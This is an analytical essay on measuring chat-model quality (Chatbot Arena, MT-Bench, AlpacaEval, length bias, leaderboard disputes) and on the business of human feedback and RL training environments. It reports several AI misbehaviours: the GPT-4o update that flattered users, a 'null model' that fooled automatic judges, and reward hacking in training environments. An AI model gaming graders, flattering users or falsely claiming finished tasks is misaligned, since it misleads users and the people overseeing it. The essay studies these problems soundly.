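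They would then train one copy of the model with a long run of reinforcement learning. They would train a second copy with supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own correct solutions, using the same amount of computing. Neither copy would have a teacher or outside tools. If reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities, most of the problems that the base model could not solve within the budget should stay unsolved. If it creates new abilities, the first copy should solve some of those problems reliably, and the second copy should do worse on them.

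A tester would have to sample the base model at least as many times as there were attempts in the training run. Otherwise, a result like Gemma's would look like a new ability even if the base model already had the ability but used it very unreliably. To be 95% sure that a base model solves a problem less than once in a million tries, a tester has to see it fail about 3 million times in a row. At the average length of the base model's AIME solutions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, that is almost 10 billion tokens for one problem, and 30 such problems would take about as many tokens as OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. Short artificial tasks like Qu's take far fewer tokens to sample, so the most practical version of the test would use tasks of that kind with much larger models and much longer training.

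## Whether human preference measures a chat model's quality

Researchers can score a reasoning model on problems whose answers a program can check. Most chatbot requests, such as for a cover letter or a plan for a weekend in Rome, have no answer key, and two good responses may share hardly a sentence. After ChatGPT's launch, many developers therefore relied on human preference, as OpenAI had with InstructGPT.

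Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that people strongly preferred tuned chat models to the base models underneath, but scores on exams such as MMLU did not reliably distinguish the two. They compared the base model LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, which they had made by tuning LLaMA on conversations. Both models correctly answered that the money supply increases when the US central bank buys bonds. When the researchers asked for three ways this affects daily life, LLaMA mostly repeated that the money supply increases, while Vicuna wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs.

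GPT-4, which the researchers used as a judge, called Vicuna's answer relevant and accurate. But Vicuna had written that a central bank's bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, when they normally push interest rates down. Most people would still choose Vicuna's answer over LLaMA's, and the result of the comparison would not show the error.

### From votes to ratings

A win rate depends on the opponent. A model that beats GPT-3 85% of the time may be worse than one that beats GPT-4 55% of the time. To put many models on one scale, leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model m a coefficient ξ_m and assumes that the probability of m beating another model m′ depends only on the difference between their coefficients:

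$$
P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}
$$

A program then finds the coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. OpenAI used the same formula to train InstructGPT's reward model, which scored individual responses instead of whole models. RLHF therefore trains a chatbot to do well at roughly what a leaderboard of votes measures, although the raters are different people.

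Leaderboards usually present the coefficients as points on a scale borrowed from chess. If one model beats another with probability p, its lead in points is:

$$
D = 400 \cdot \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)
$$

Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. On the Elo scale, which multiplies the base-10 logarithm of the odds by 400, that is a lead of about 301 points. When GPT-3 was given a good prefix, InstructGPT won 71% of the time, a lead of about 156 points. The prefix therefore closed 48% of the gap in Elo points, compared with 40% in win rates. The margin of error also looks larger in Elo points, since a win rate of 85%, plus or minus three percentage points, corresponds to a lead of 263 to 346 points.

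| Lead in rating points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 300 | 84.9% |

The formula lets a leaderboard compare models that voters haven't compared directly. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. They multiply to 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. But voters might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity, and C to A for jokes, and then no set of ratings could predict all three results.

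### Chatbot Arena

Researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the best-known leaderboard of this kind, Chatbot Arena, in April 2023. A visitor types any request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

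The site showed some pairs of models more often than others, especially pairs of similar strength, which take more votes to rank. To stop common pairs from dominating the ratings, the researchers divided each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair. They first used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, but switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.

A rating does not show who voted. Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Staff at a hospital or a bank might have quite different tastes.

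The mix of prompts matters even more. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo compare GPT-4's answers with those of Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, a lead of nearly 600 points, but only 53% on film recommendations, a lead of about 23. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. If visitors had asked only about films, the leaderboard would have ranked the two models nearly equal.

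A vote also doesn't include a reason. A voter may have run the code in both answers or may have liked the friendlier opening. Chiang and colleagues checked how careful the voters were by giving a random sample of past comparisons to graduate students, who spent three to five minutes on each and checked the facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

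In this sample, those mistakes made the better model's lead look smaller than it was. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, while the two students preferred it 89% and 87% of the time. These preferences correspond to leads of about 254 rating points for the voters and about 370 and 329 for the students.

Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, was much more critical of Arena's votes. Its staff examined 500 of them and disagreed with 52%. Surge competes with Arena for the same customers, so it has an interest in this result. But the two findings may conflict less than they appear to, because Chiang and colleagues compared a strong model with clearly weaker ones, which makes agreement easy. People mostly use a leaderboard to choose between the top models, which are closely matched, so reasonable judges will disagree about them far more often.

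Ratings also can't show whether voters have become harder to please, the subject of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The predictions depend only on differences between coefficients, so all the ratings could stay the same if voters came to expect more from every model equally. The share of voters who press "both are bad" would be better evidence.

### Models as judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, and a developer may want to test dozens of versions of a model in a week. Zheng and colleagues therefore also built MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 instead of human voters. It has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and role play, each with a follow-up. A model might have to write a travel post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 gives each of the 160 answers a score out of 10, and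 the model's result is the average.

To check GPT-4's judgement, the researchers compared its choices between pairs of answers with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result helped make model judges popular, but it excludes ties and any pair on which GPT-4's choice changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. With those included, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, compared with 33% for random guesses. GPT-4 still predicted a person's vote about as well as another person did, but neither was very good on close calls.

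MT-Bench scores and exam scores turned out to measure different things. The table gives some of the results from Zheng and colleagues.

| Model | Tuning data | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.8 million tokens | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B | 370 million tokens | 52.1 | 6.39 |
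| GPT-3.5 | Not given | 70.0 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | Not given | 86.4 | 8.99 |

About 3,000 conversations were enough to double the small model's MT-Bench score, while its exam score rose by only two points. Tuning on nearly 80 times as much data then raised the exam score by another ten points, and the MT-Bench score hardly moved. The exam had missed the first improvement and the judge missed the second. (Gudibande and colleagues' imitations of ChatGPT, tuned on similar conversations, showed no such gain, so the second improvement may depend on details of the training.)

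AlpacaEval, from researchers at Stanford University, tests models on single requests instead of conversations. The tested model and a fixed opponent each answer 805 instructions, and a judge model estimates the probability that the first answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The opponent was originally text-davinci-003, according to Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, and later became GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. The developers checked the method against 20,000 human judgements. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean the same order) with Chatbot Arena's.

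Model judges have faults that a human voter would mostly not share. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time and otherwise usually favoured whichever came first. An early version of Anthropic's Claude gave the same verdict only 24% of the time. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, including answers to simple problems that it could solve when asked separately. When it was given a correct solution for comparison, it made this mistake in only 3 of 20.

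*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction. The paper reports a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, even after a correction for length, and a score of 9.55 on MT-Bench, higher than the 8.99 that Zheng and colleagues had reported for GPT-4. No human voter would prefer the same irrelevant text across AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, so the trick must have exploited the automatic judge. This is weak evidence about ordinary models, whose developers were not trying to fool the judge in this way, but it means that a high automatic score proves little unless someone has also read the answers.

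### Longer answers and tidier ones

Both people and model judges tend to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a developer could gain from this on AlpacaEval. Against its own ordinary answers, a version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Changing that one sentence in the prompt moved the model by about 313 rating points, slightly more than InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3.

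To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula to the judge's past decisions. It predicts the probability that model m's answer z_m beats the baseline's answer z_b to an instruction x:

$$
q = \sigma\!\left((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)
$$

The function σ is the same one that turns a score into a probability in the reward model's formula. The θ terms stand for the general quality of the two models. The middle term stands for the effect of length, where s is the typical size of the difference in length and tanh flattens the curve, so that a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. The last term allows for how difficult the instruction is and how each model copes with difficulty. After fitting the formula to the data, the researchers set the middle term to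 zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long.

With this correction, the win rate of the same GPT-4 model ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, a spread of about 68 rating points instead of 313. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Models that gave short answers moved up the ranking, including one version of GPT-4 that gained 20 places, and open models trained with RLHF fell the most. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

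The correction reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers. Length also probably shouldn't always be discounted, since a user who asks how to rewire a plug needs all the steps. The correction doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it will sometimes penalise a model for being thorough.

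Arena's operators introduced a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. Their "style control" adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for an answer's length and its number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had the largest effect. The correction changed the rankings, which is direct evidence that voters were rewarding presentation as well as content. Earlier results with imitation models that misled raters had already suggested this.

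### The Leaderboard Illusion

By 2025, investors and journalists were treating Arena's ratings as news, and Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. He was discussing *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in which Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million comparisons and 243 models and accused the site of favouring a few large companies. Several of them worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site rarely showed one of those models.

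Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing, in which a company could enter several versions of an unreleased model under false names, see how they scored, and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and found none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. Each score is the model's true rating plus some luck, and the highest score usually belongs to a version with good luck. If β̂₁ to β̂_N are the estimated ratings of N versions of the same quality, then:

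$$
E\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \ldots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > E\big[\hat\beta_k\big]
$$

Suppose each rating has a margin of error of 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. The highest-rated of 27 identical versions will then be rated about 20 points too high on average. That would raise its expected win rate against an equal model from 50% to about 53%, a small difference, but closely ranked models can be only a few points apart.

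Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In both cases the margins of error overlapped, so even the second difference may be mostly luck.

LMArena disputed how large the effect was in practice. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. This reasoning is sound, because the luck that raised the original score doesn't carry over to new votes. Doubling the number of votes after selection should roughly halve the inflation.

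Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains from a simulation, but they reported its result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected, apparently rightly, that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ from one another, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

When the versions do differ, LMArena and its critics disagree about what the site is for. LMArena argued that the leaderboard serves its purpose if private tests help a company find the version people like best. Singh and colleagues feared that companies would find the version that suits Arena's voters and neglect everything else. To test this, they tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the Arena share from none to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test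 made of Arena prompts, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the test had only 500 prompts and used a model as the judge, so it did not prove that the model would do better with Arena's voters. That is true, but the experiment does show that training on Arena-style prompts can double a model's score on similar prompts without making it much better in general.

The companies whose models appear most often also collect the most data for such practice. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, and open models about 9%. LMArena called the figure for open models far too low, since its own statistics put it at 40.9%. Most of that dispute is about definitions. The 9% covers only models whose developers publish everything, and adding the 30% for models with public parameters brings the total to about 39%.

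LMArena denied that its policy was secret or that it favoured large companies, and said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. It still promised to state clearly that any company could test several versions, and to mark retired models. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would also label the winner's score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing any score.

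### Llama 4 and the flattering GPT-4o

Two episodes in April 2025 showed what can happen when a developer relies too much on preference. Meta released its Llama 4 models that month and advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. But the rated model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. According to Surge AI, the experimental version answered a question about the time with a list of options, bold text and emojis instead of a simple reply.

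The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. When they added the released version, it ranked far lower. The two versions presumably shared the same pretraining, so the gap shows how much post-training alone can change a preference rating. Customers who chose Maverick for its high rating got a different version from the one that received it.

Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and endorse almost anything they said. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Users who tried the new version before the launch had seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

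The users in this case may have reported their reactions accurately, without overlooking a mistake, but they rated the answer when they read it, before they could judge how things turned out. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up and regret it a year later. More votes or more attentive voters would not fix this, because nobody asks users again after the outcome is known.

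### The case for asking people

No alternative can replace human votes for open-ended requests. LLaMA and Vicuna would have scored fairly similarly on a multiple-choice exam, though only Vicuna was useful as an assistant. Visitors to Arena write their own requests, so a model can't have memorised the questions, and they can't vote for a brand because the models' names are hidden. Dubois and colleagues built a cheaper substitute but still measured it against Arena's human votes. They treated Arena as a "silver standard" because it was the largest public source of human judgements, while acknowledging that its voters might favour surface features over facts. Human preference is still an important reference for checking automatic judges, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026).

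How far to trust a vote depends mainly on whether the voter can recognise a good answer. When someone asks for a wedding speech, their liking it is most of what makes it good, but their preference is nearly irrelevant when they ask whether two medicines are safe to take together. Raters liked the smallest InstructGPT on requests that were mostly for writing and ideas, even though tuning had made it slightly less truthful, which fits this distinction. Zheng and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers use both preference tests and exams, and the evidence since then supports this.

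### Arena in late 2026

The university project is now a company called Arena, and its largest customers include the developers whose models it ranks. It raised $100 million in May 2025 in a round led by a16z and the University of California's investment office, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. It raised another $150 million in January 2026. Its most recent round, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures in October 2026, raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

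Arena earns money by selling detailed evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. When it announced its January funding, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with, and claimed more than 5 million monthly users. A business that ranks its own customers has a conflict of interest, even if it treats them fairly. Publishing the votes and the method lets outsiders check the rankings, and the Berkeley researchers published much of their early data.

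Arena no longer relies on preference alone. It now also measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out longer tasks, such as coding and analysing documents. Alongside its October funding, it launched an alignment ranking, described in IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*. The ranking covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. A user who glances at two answers would easily miss these problems.

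Developers had also begun to emphasise tests that programs can check. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, led with scores in mathematics and coding. Such tests suit models that people use to get a job done. But a model can learn to pass the test without doing the task properly, which is a version of the problem that Singh and colleagues described. Arena now makes this argument in favour of its own services, and claims that fixed tests stop working once a model can detect that it is being tested.

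## How money and staff moved to post-training

At the start of 2023, a company with a language model and a fixed budget could spend it on pretraining a bigger model or tuning the one it had. ChatGPT's reception made tuning look like the better investment. Measuring how much better requires a common unit for the two kinds of improvement.

### What tuning is worth in pretraining compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggest a unit called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with compute C and then tunes it, and the tuned model scores p* on some test. The researchers estimate how much pretraining compute, C′, an untuned model would need to reach the same score. The gain is the ratio of the two:

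$$
\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}
$$

If the gain is 5, tuning has raised the score by as much as five times the pretraining compute would have.

OpenAI pretrained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so compute was proportional to the number of parameters, and the 175-billion-parameter model took about 135 times as much as the 1.3-billion-parameter one. Contractors preferred the tuned small model to the untuned large one, which implies that tuning helped more than a 135-fold increase in pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues got a much higher figure by treating the two stages of tuning separately. From OpenAI's chart of win rates, they judged that supervised fine-tuning had helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and that RLHF had then helped more than a further 130-fold increase. Multiplied together, these make tuning worth more than a 3,900-fold increase.

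They called this figure overly optimistic because the reinforcement learning had trained the model to satisfy the contractors' preferences, which the test also measured. The figure also depends on how much an untuned model improves with size. If a larger GPT-3 still responds to a request for a story by listing more writing assignments, extra pretraining hardly raises its win rate, and even a modest benefit from tuning will appear equivalent to an enormous increase in compute.

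Another of Davidson and colleagues' estimates shows how misleading such figures can be. They credit InstructGPT with a gain of more than 130 on TruthfulQA because its 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the largest GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues found that this version was slightly less truthful than the untuned model of the same size. If both results use the same measure, GPT-3 must have become less truthful as it grew. That decline would explain the gain, and tuning would not have helped the small model. On many other language tests, Davidson and colleagues found no gain from InstructGPT's training.

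Tuning can make economic sense even if it doesn't match a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance on some test more than a fivefold increase would, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. Increasing that compute fivefold would cost another $200 million, while fine-tuning with 1% as much compute would cost $500,000. But more pretraining tends to improve everything a model does, while tuning often improves only a few things. These figures also leave out labour, which is a large part of the cost of collecting human feedback.

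A small tuned model is also cheaper to run, a saving that the ratio does not include. The arithmetic needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model with 1.3 billion parameters needs far less of it than one with 175 billion. The saving recurs with every answer, which matters to a company offering a chatbot free to millions of people.

### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic after the launch

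Davidson and colleagues published their estimates in December 2023, after the large laboratories had already moved money and staff to post-training. None of those laboratories published a post-training budget that year, so the evidence consists of hiring, reorganisations and press reports.

In January 2023, Semafor reported that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 contractors in the previous six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 60% of them labelled data, and the rest were programmers who wrote examples of software work for the models to learn from. OpenAI had only about 375 employees of its own at the time. It also set up a dedicated post-training team. Barret Zoph, who joined shortly before ChatGPT's launch, wrote when he left in 2024 that he had helped John Schulman and others build it from scratch.

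By May 2024, the current GPT-4 was rated about 100 points above the original on Chatbot Arena, enough to win about 64% of comparisons between them. In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman attributed most of the improvement to post-training. He was describing his own team's work, however, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of post-training.

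Google first used its own staff to improve Bard, its rival to ChatGPT. CNBC reported in February 2023 that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had asked employees to spend two to four hours testing Bard, and that the company wanted them to rewrite its poor answers. A rewritten answer is the same kind of data that OpenAI's contractors had produced for supervised fine-tuning. By July, according to Bloomberg, Google was also using contractors employed by Appen and Accenture to check Bard's answers. In April, Google had merged its Brain research group with DeepMind. The merger shows how seriously Google took the competition, but it doesn't show how much Google spent on tuning, because it covered nearly all of the two groups' research.

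Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, didn't need to change direction as much. It had trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It opened Claude to customers in March 2023. Amazon committed billions of dollars to Anthropic later that year, but that money paid for the whole company, including pretraining, so it can't be counted as spending on post-training.

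### The data behind Llama 2

Meta published much more detail than its competitors. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes how the company turned its base models into chatbots for release in July 2023. Meta started with public collections of instructions, including Google's Flan data, but found the examples too uniform and often too poor for conversation. Results improved when it set aside millions of these examples and used several thousand better ones from hired annotators. It stopped commissioning example answers at 27,540.

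Meta had another reason to stop paying annotators to write answers. When it compared 180 of their answers with answers from the tuned model, the model's were often just as good. Meta therefore had annotators spend more of their time comparing answers.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model and chose one, then recorded whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or hardly better at all. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons, about 51 for every example answer it had commissioned.

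| Preference data | Comparisons | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 371 |
| OpenAI, answers found by browsing the web | 13,333 | 237 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | 252 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 | 153 |
| Meta, helpfulness and safety | 1,418,091 | 799 |

Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches because they go out of date. A reward model learns to score the kinds of responses the current chatbot writes, and it becomes less accurate once further training changes those responses. Meta therefore had to collect new comparisons from its latest chatbot before each round of training, and trained five successive versions with RLHF. A company that works like this needs annotators for months, whereas OpenAI's first experiment needed a single set of rankings.

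Many of the comparisons were close calls. The reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choice 81% of the time when they had marked one response as significantly more helpful, and 55% of the time, little better than chance, when they had hardly seen a difference. But its accuracy was still rising with the amount of data when the project ended, which gave Meta a reason to buy more.

Touvron and colleagues did not say what Meta paid for the comparisons or how long they took. As a rough illustration, if each took five minutes and cost Meta the equivalent of $20 an hour, the annotators worked about 118,000 hours and Meta paid about $2.4 million. Pretraining the largest model took 1.72 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, which would cost about $3.4 million at $2 an hour. The prices are assumptions, but reasonable ones, and they put the cost of the human labour in the same range as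 the cost of the computing. Post-training can therefore use a tiny share of the compute and still take a large share of the spending.

### Spending that ChatGPT started, and spending it sped up

Some of this work began before ChatGPT launched. Anthropic described an assistant trained with RLHF in April 2022, and Anthropic's two sets of comparisons in the table came from that project. DeepMind described its assistant, Sparrow, in September. OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and was already testing and tuning it when ChatGPT launched. OpenAI hired its 1,000 contractors over six months that also began well before the launch, so ChatGPT's success can't be why it started recruiting.

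Meta is a better candidate for a company that ChatGPT pushed into large-scale preference training. According to the model card, Meta trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. But Meta had already put a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022 to learn from users' feedback. Without ChatGPT, Meta would probably still have trained chatbots on human feedback, though perhaps not with the 1.4 million comparisons it used for Llama 2.

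ChatGPT had a more direct effect on what companies released. Google had kept LaMDA in limited testing and Anthropic had not released Claude, yet both released chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's launch. A company with a public chatbot has to keep correcting the chatbot's mistakes, and its competitors' progress gives it a reason to keep paying for tuning. ChatGPT therefore seems to have made RLHF, which had been a research project, a regular expense.

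ChatGPT's success explains less about what happened after 2024. By then, developers were increasingly paying for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in response to the results of o1 and DeepSeek-R1. ChatGPT's popularity had shown that people liked a model tuned on human preferences, but it was not evidence that a much larger investment in a different kind of training would be worthwhile.

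### From Scale AI to Mercor

Most laboratories buy their human data from specialist suppliers. In 2022, OpenAI used Scale AI, which was founded in 2016 and had earlier labelled images for makers of self-driving cars. Its competitor Surge AI concentrated on language. According to Reuters, Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale.

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at more than $29 billion. As part of the deal, Meta hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Other laboratories had reason not to show their training plans to a supplier that a competitor nearly half owned, and Scale lost important contracts with Google and OpenAI, according to Dataconomy.

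The companies that gained the most were those that recruit experts. Mercor, which started in 2023 as a hiring tool, finds lawyers, doctors and scientists to write problems and assess answers. The table gives revenue before the companies pay their contractors. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it overstates what a growing company earned over the past year.

| Company | Period | Revenue |
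|---|---|---|
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million |
| Mercor | June 2026, annualized | $2 billion |
| Handshake | 2026, annualized | Over $1 billion |
| Micro1 | 2026, annualized | $500 million |

The first two figures come from The Information's reporting on company documents, as summarised in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). The others come from TechCrunch, as relayed by Inc. Russia. Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Developers of AI models provided 91% of that revenue, so the company depends heavily on a few customers. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed by July. Investors still valued Mercor at $20 billion when it raised $750 million in November, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

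A similar industry has grown up in China. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that developers there pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, roughly $150 to $440, for one record of someone using a piece of software, and up to about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. Buyers have become more suspicious and now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helped. They have blacklisted some suppliers whose data turned out to be very poor.

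American companies also sell to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates these sales at roughly half a billion dollars. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and is looking for clients among Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### Pay and working conditions

The people who made early chatbots fit for public use often earned very little. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had paid Sama, an outsourcing company, $12.50 an hour for work by labellers in Kenya, who took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. They read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such text. This work was different from ranking a chatbot's answers, but OpenAI could not have released ChatGPT to the public in the same way without such a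 filter.

Some of the Bard raters Bloomberg interviewed in 2023 earned $14 an hour, and their instructions sometimes allowed three minutes to check an answer. A rater who has to judge medical or legal answers that quickly will often have to go by how convincing the answers sound. Low pay and short deadlines may therefore have contributed to chatbots sounding more certain than they should.

Experts can charge much more, because fewer people can find models' mistakes as the models improve. Labelbox, another supplier, says about 20% of its contractors earn more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% earn more than $120, according to ForkLog. These rates cover only the best-paid contractors, so they are little guide to what workers who still do simpler labelling earn.

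### Feedback from models

Developers have also replaced many human judgements with judgements from models. Anthropic described an early version of this method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. A language model reads two responses and a written principle, such as one about avoiding harm, and chooses the response that fits the principle better. The developer trains a reward model on those choices, much as OpenAI had done with its contractors' rankings. People still write the principles but don't have to judge each pair.

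*TaP* (2025), a project that uses models to produce preference data, tested how closely models' preferences match people's on 300 prompts. It reports that human annotators agreed with one another a little less than 80% of the time, people and models agreed about 80% to 90% of the time, and models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. High agreement between models doesn't show that their choices are right, because models can share a bias. If they all prefer longer answers, they will agree on the longer answer even when it is worse.

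Human work often remains part of the process. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers gave models nearly the same labelling guidelines as their human annotators, along with up to eight similar pairs from a smaller, trusted set, so that a few careful human judgements could guide many more automatic ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta still asked people to choose between responses, and sometimes to edit the better one, but took many of its example answers from its own latest models.

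### Building places to practise

The newest purchases are training environments, in which a model takes actions and a program or another model scores the result. For example, a model might have to make a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader would compare its table with a correct one. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI was working mostly on reinforcement learning by February 2026.

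Developers need copies of websites because a model learns from many attempts at the same task. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the example of buying something from Amazon. A developer can easily check whether the right item arrived, but Amazon would block a thousand programs that all tried the same purchase. The developer therefore has to build an imitation shop, which takes a lot of work to do well.

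Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI, a research group. Most put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack could cost about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as a shared licence. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. A developer that buys 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each would therefore spend $10 million on the tasks and $24 million on training with them. Even a cheap task is a bad purchase if it teaches the model nothing, because the developer wastes more on computing than it spent on the task.

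A task is useless for training if the model always fails or always succeeds, because its attempts all get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. Buyers often want the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at first. They also worry about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the job, for instance by finding the corrected version of a program instead of fixing the bug. Suppliers have to test their graders repeatedly to prevent this, which is one reason they find it hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality.

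Total spending is uncertain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at only tens of millions a year. The two figures cover different things, and companies don't always spend what they discuss. ForkLog reports secondhand that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments together in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030.

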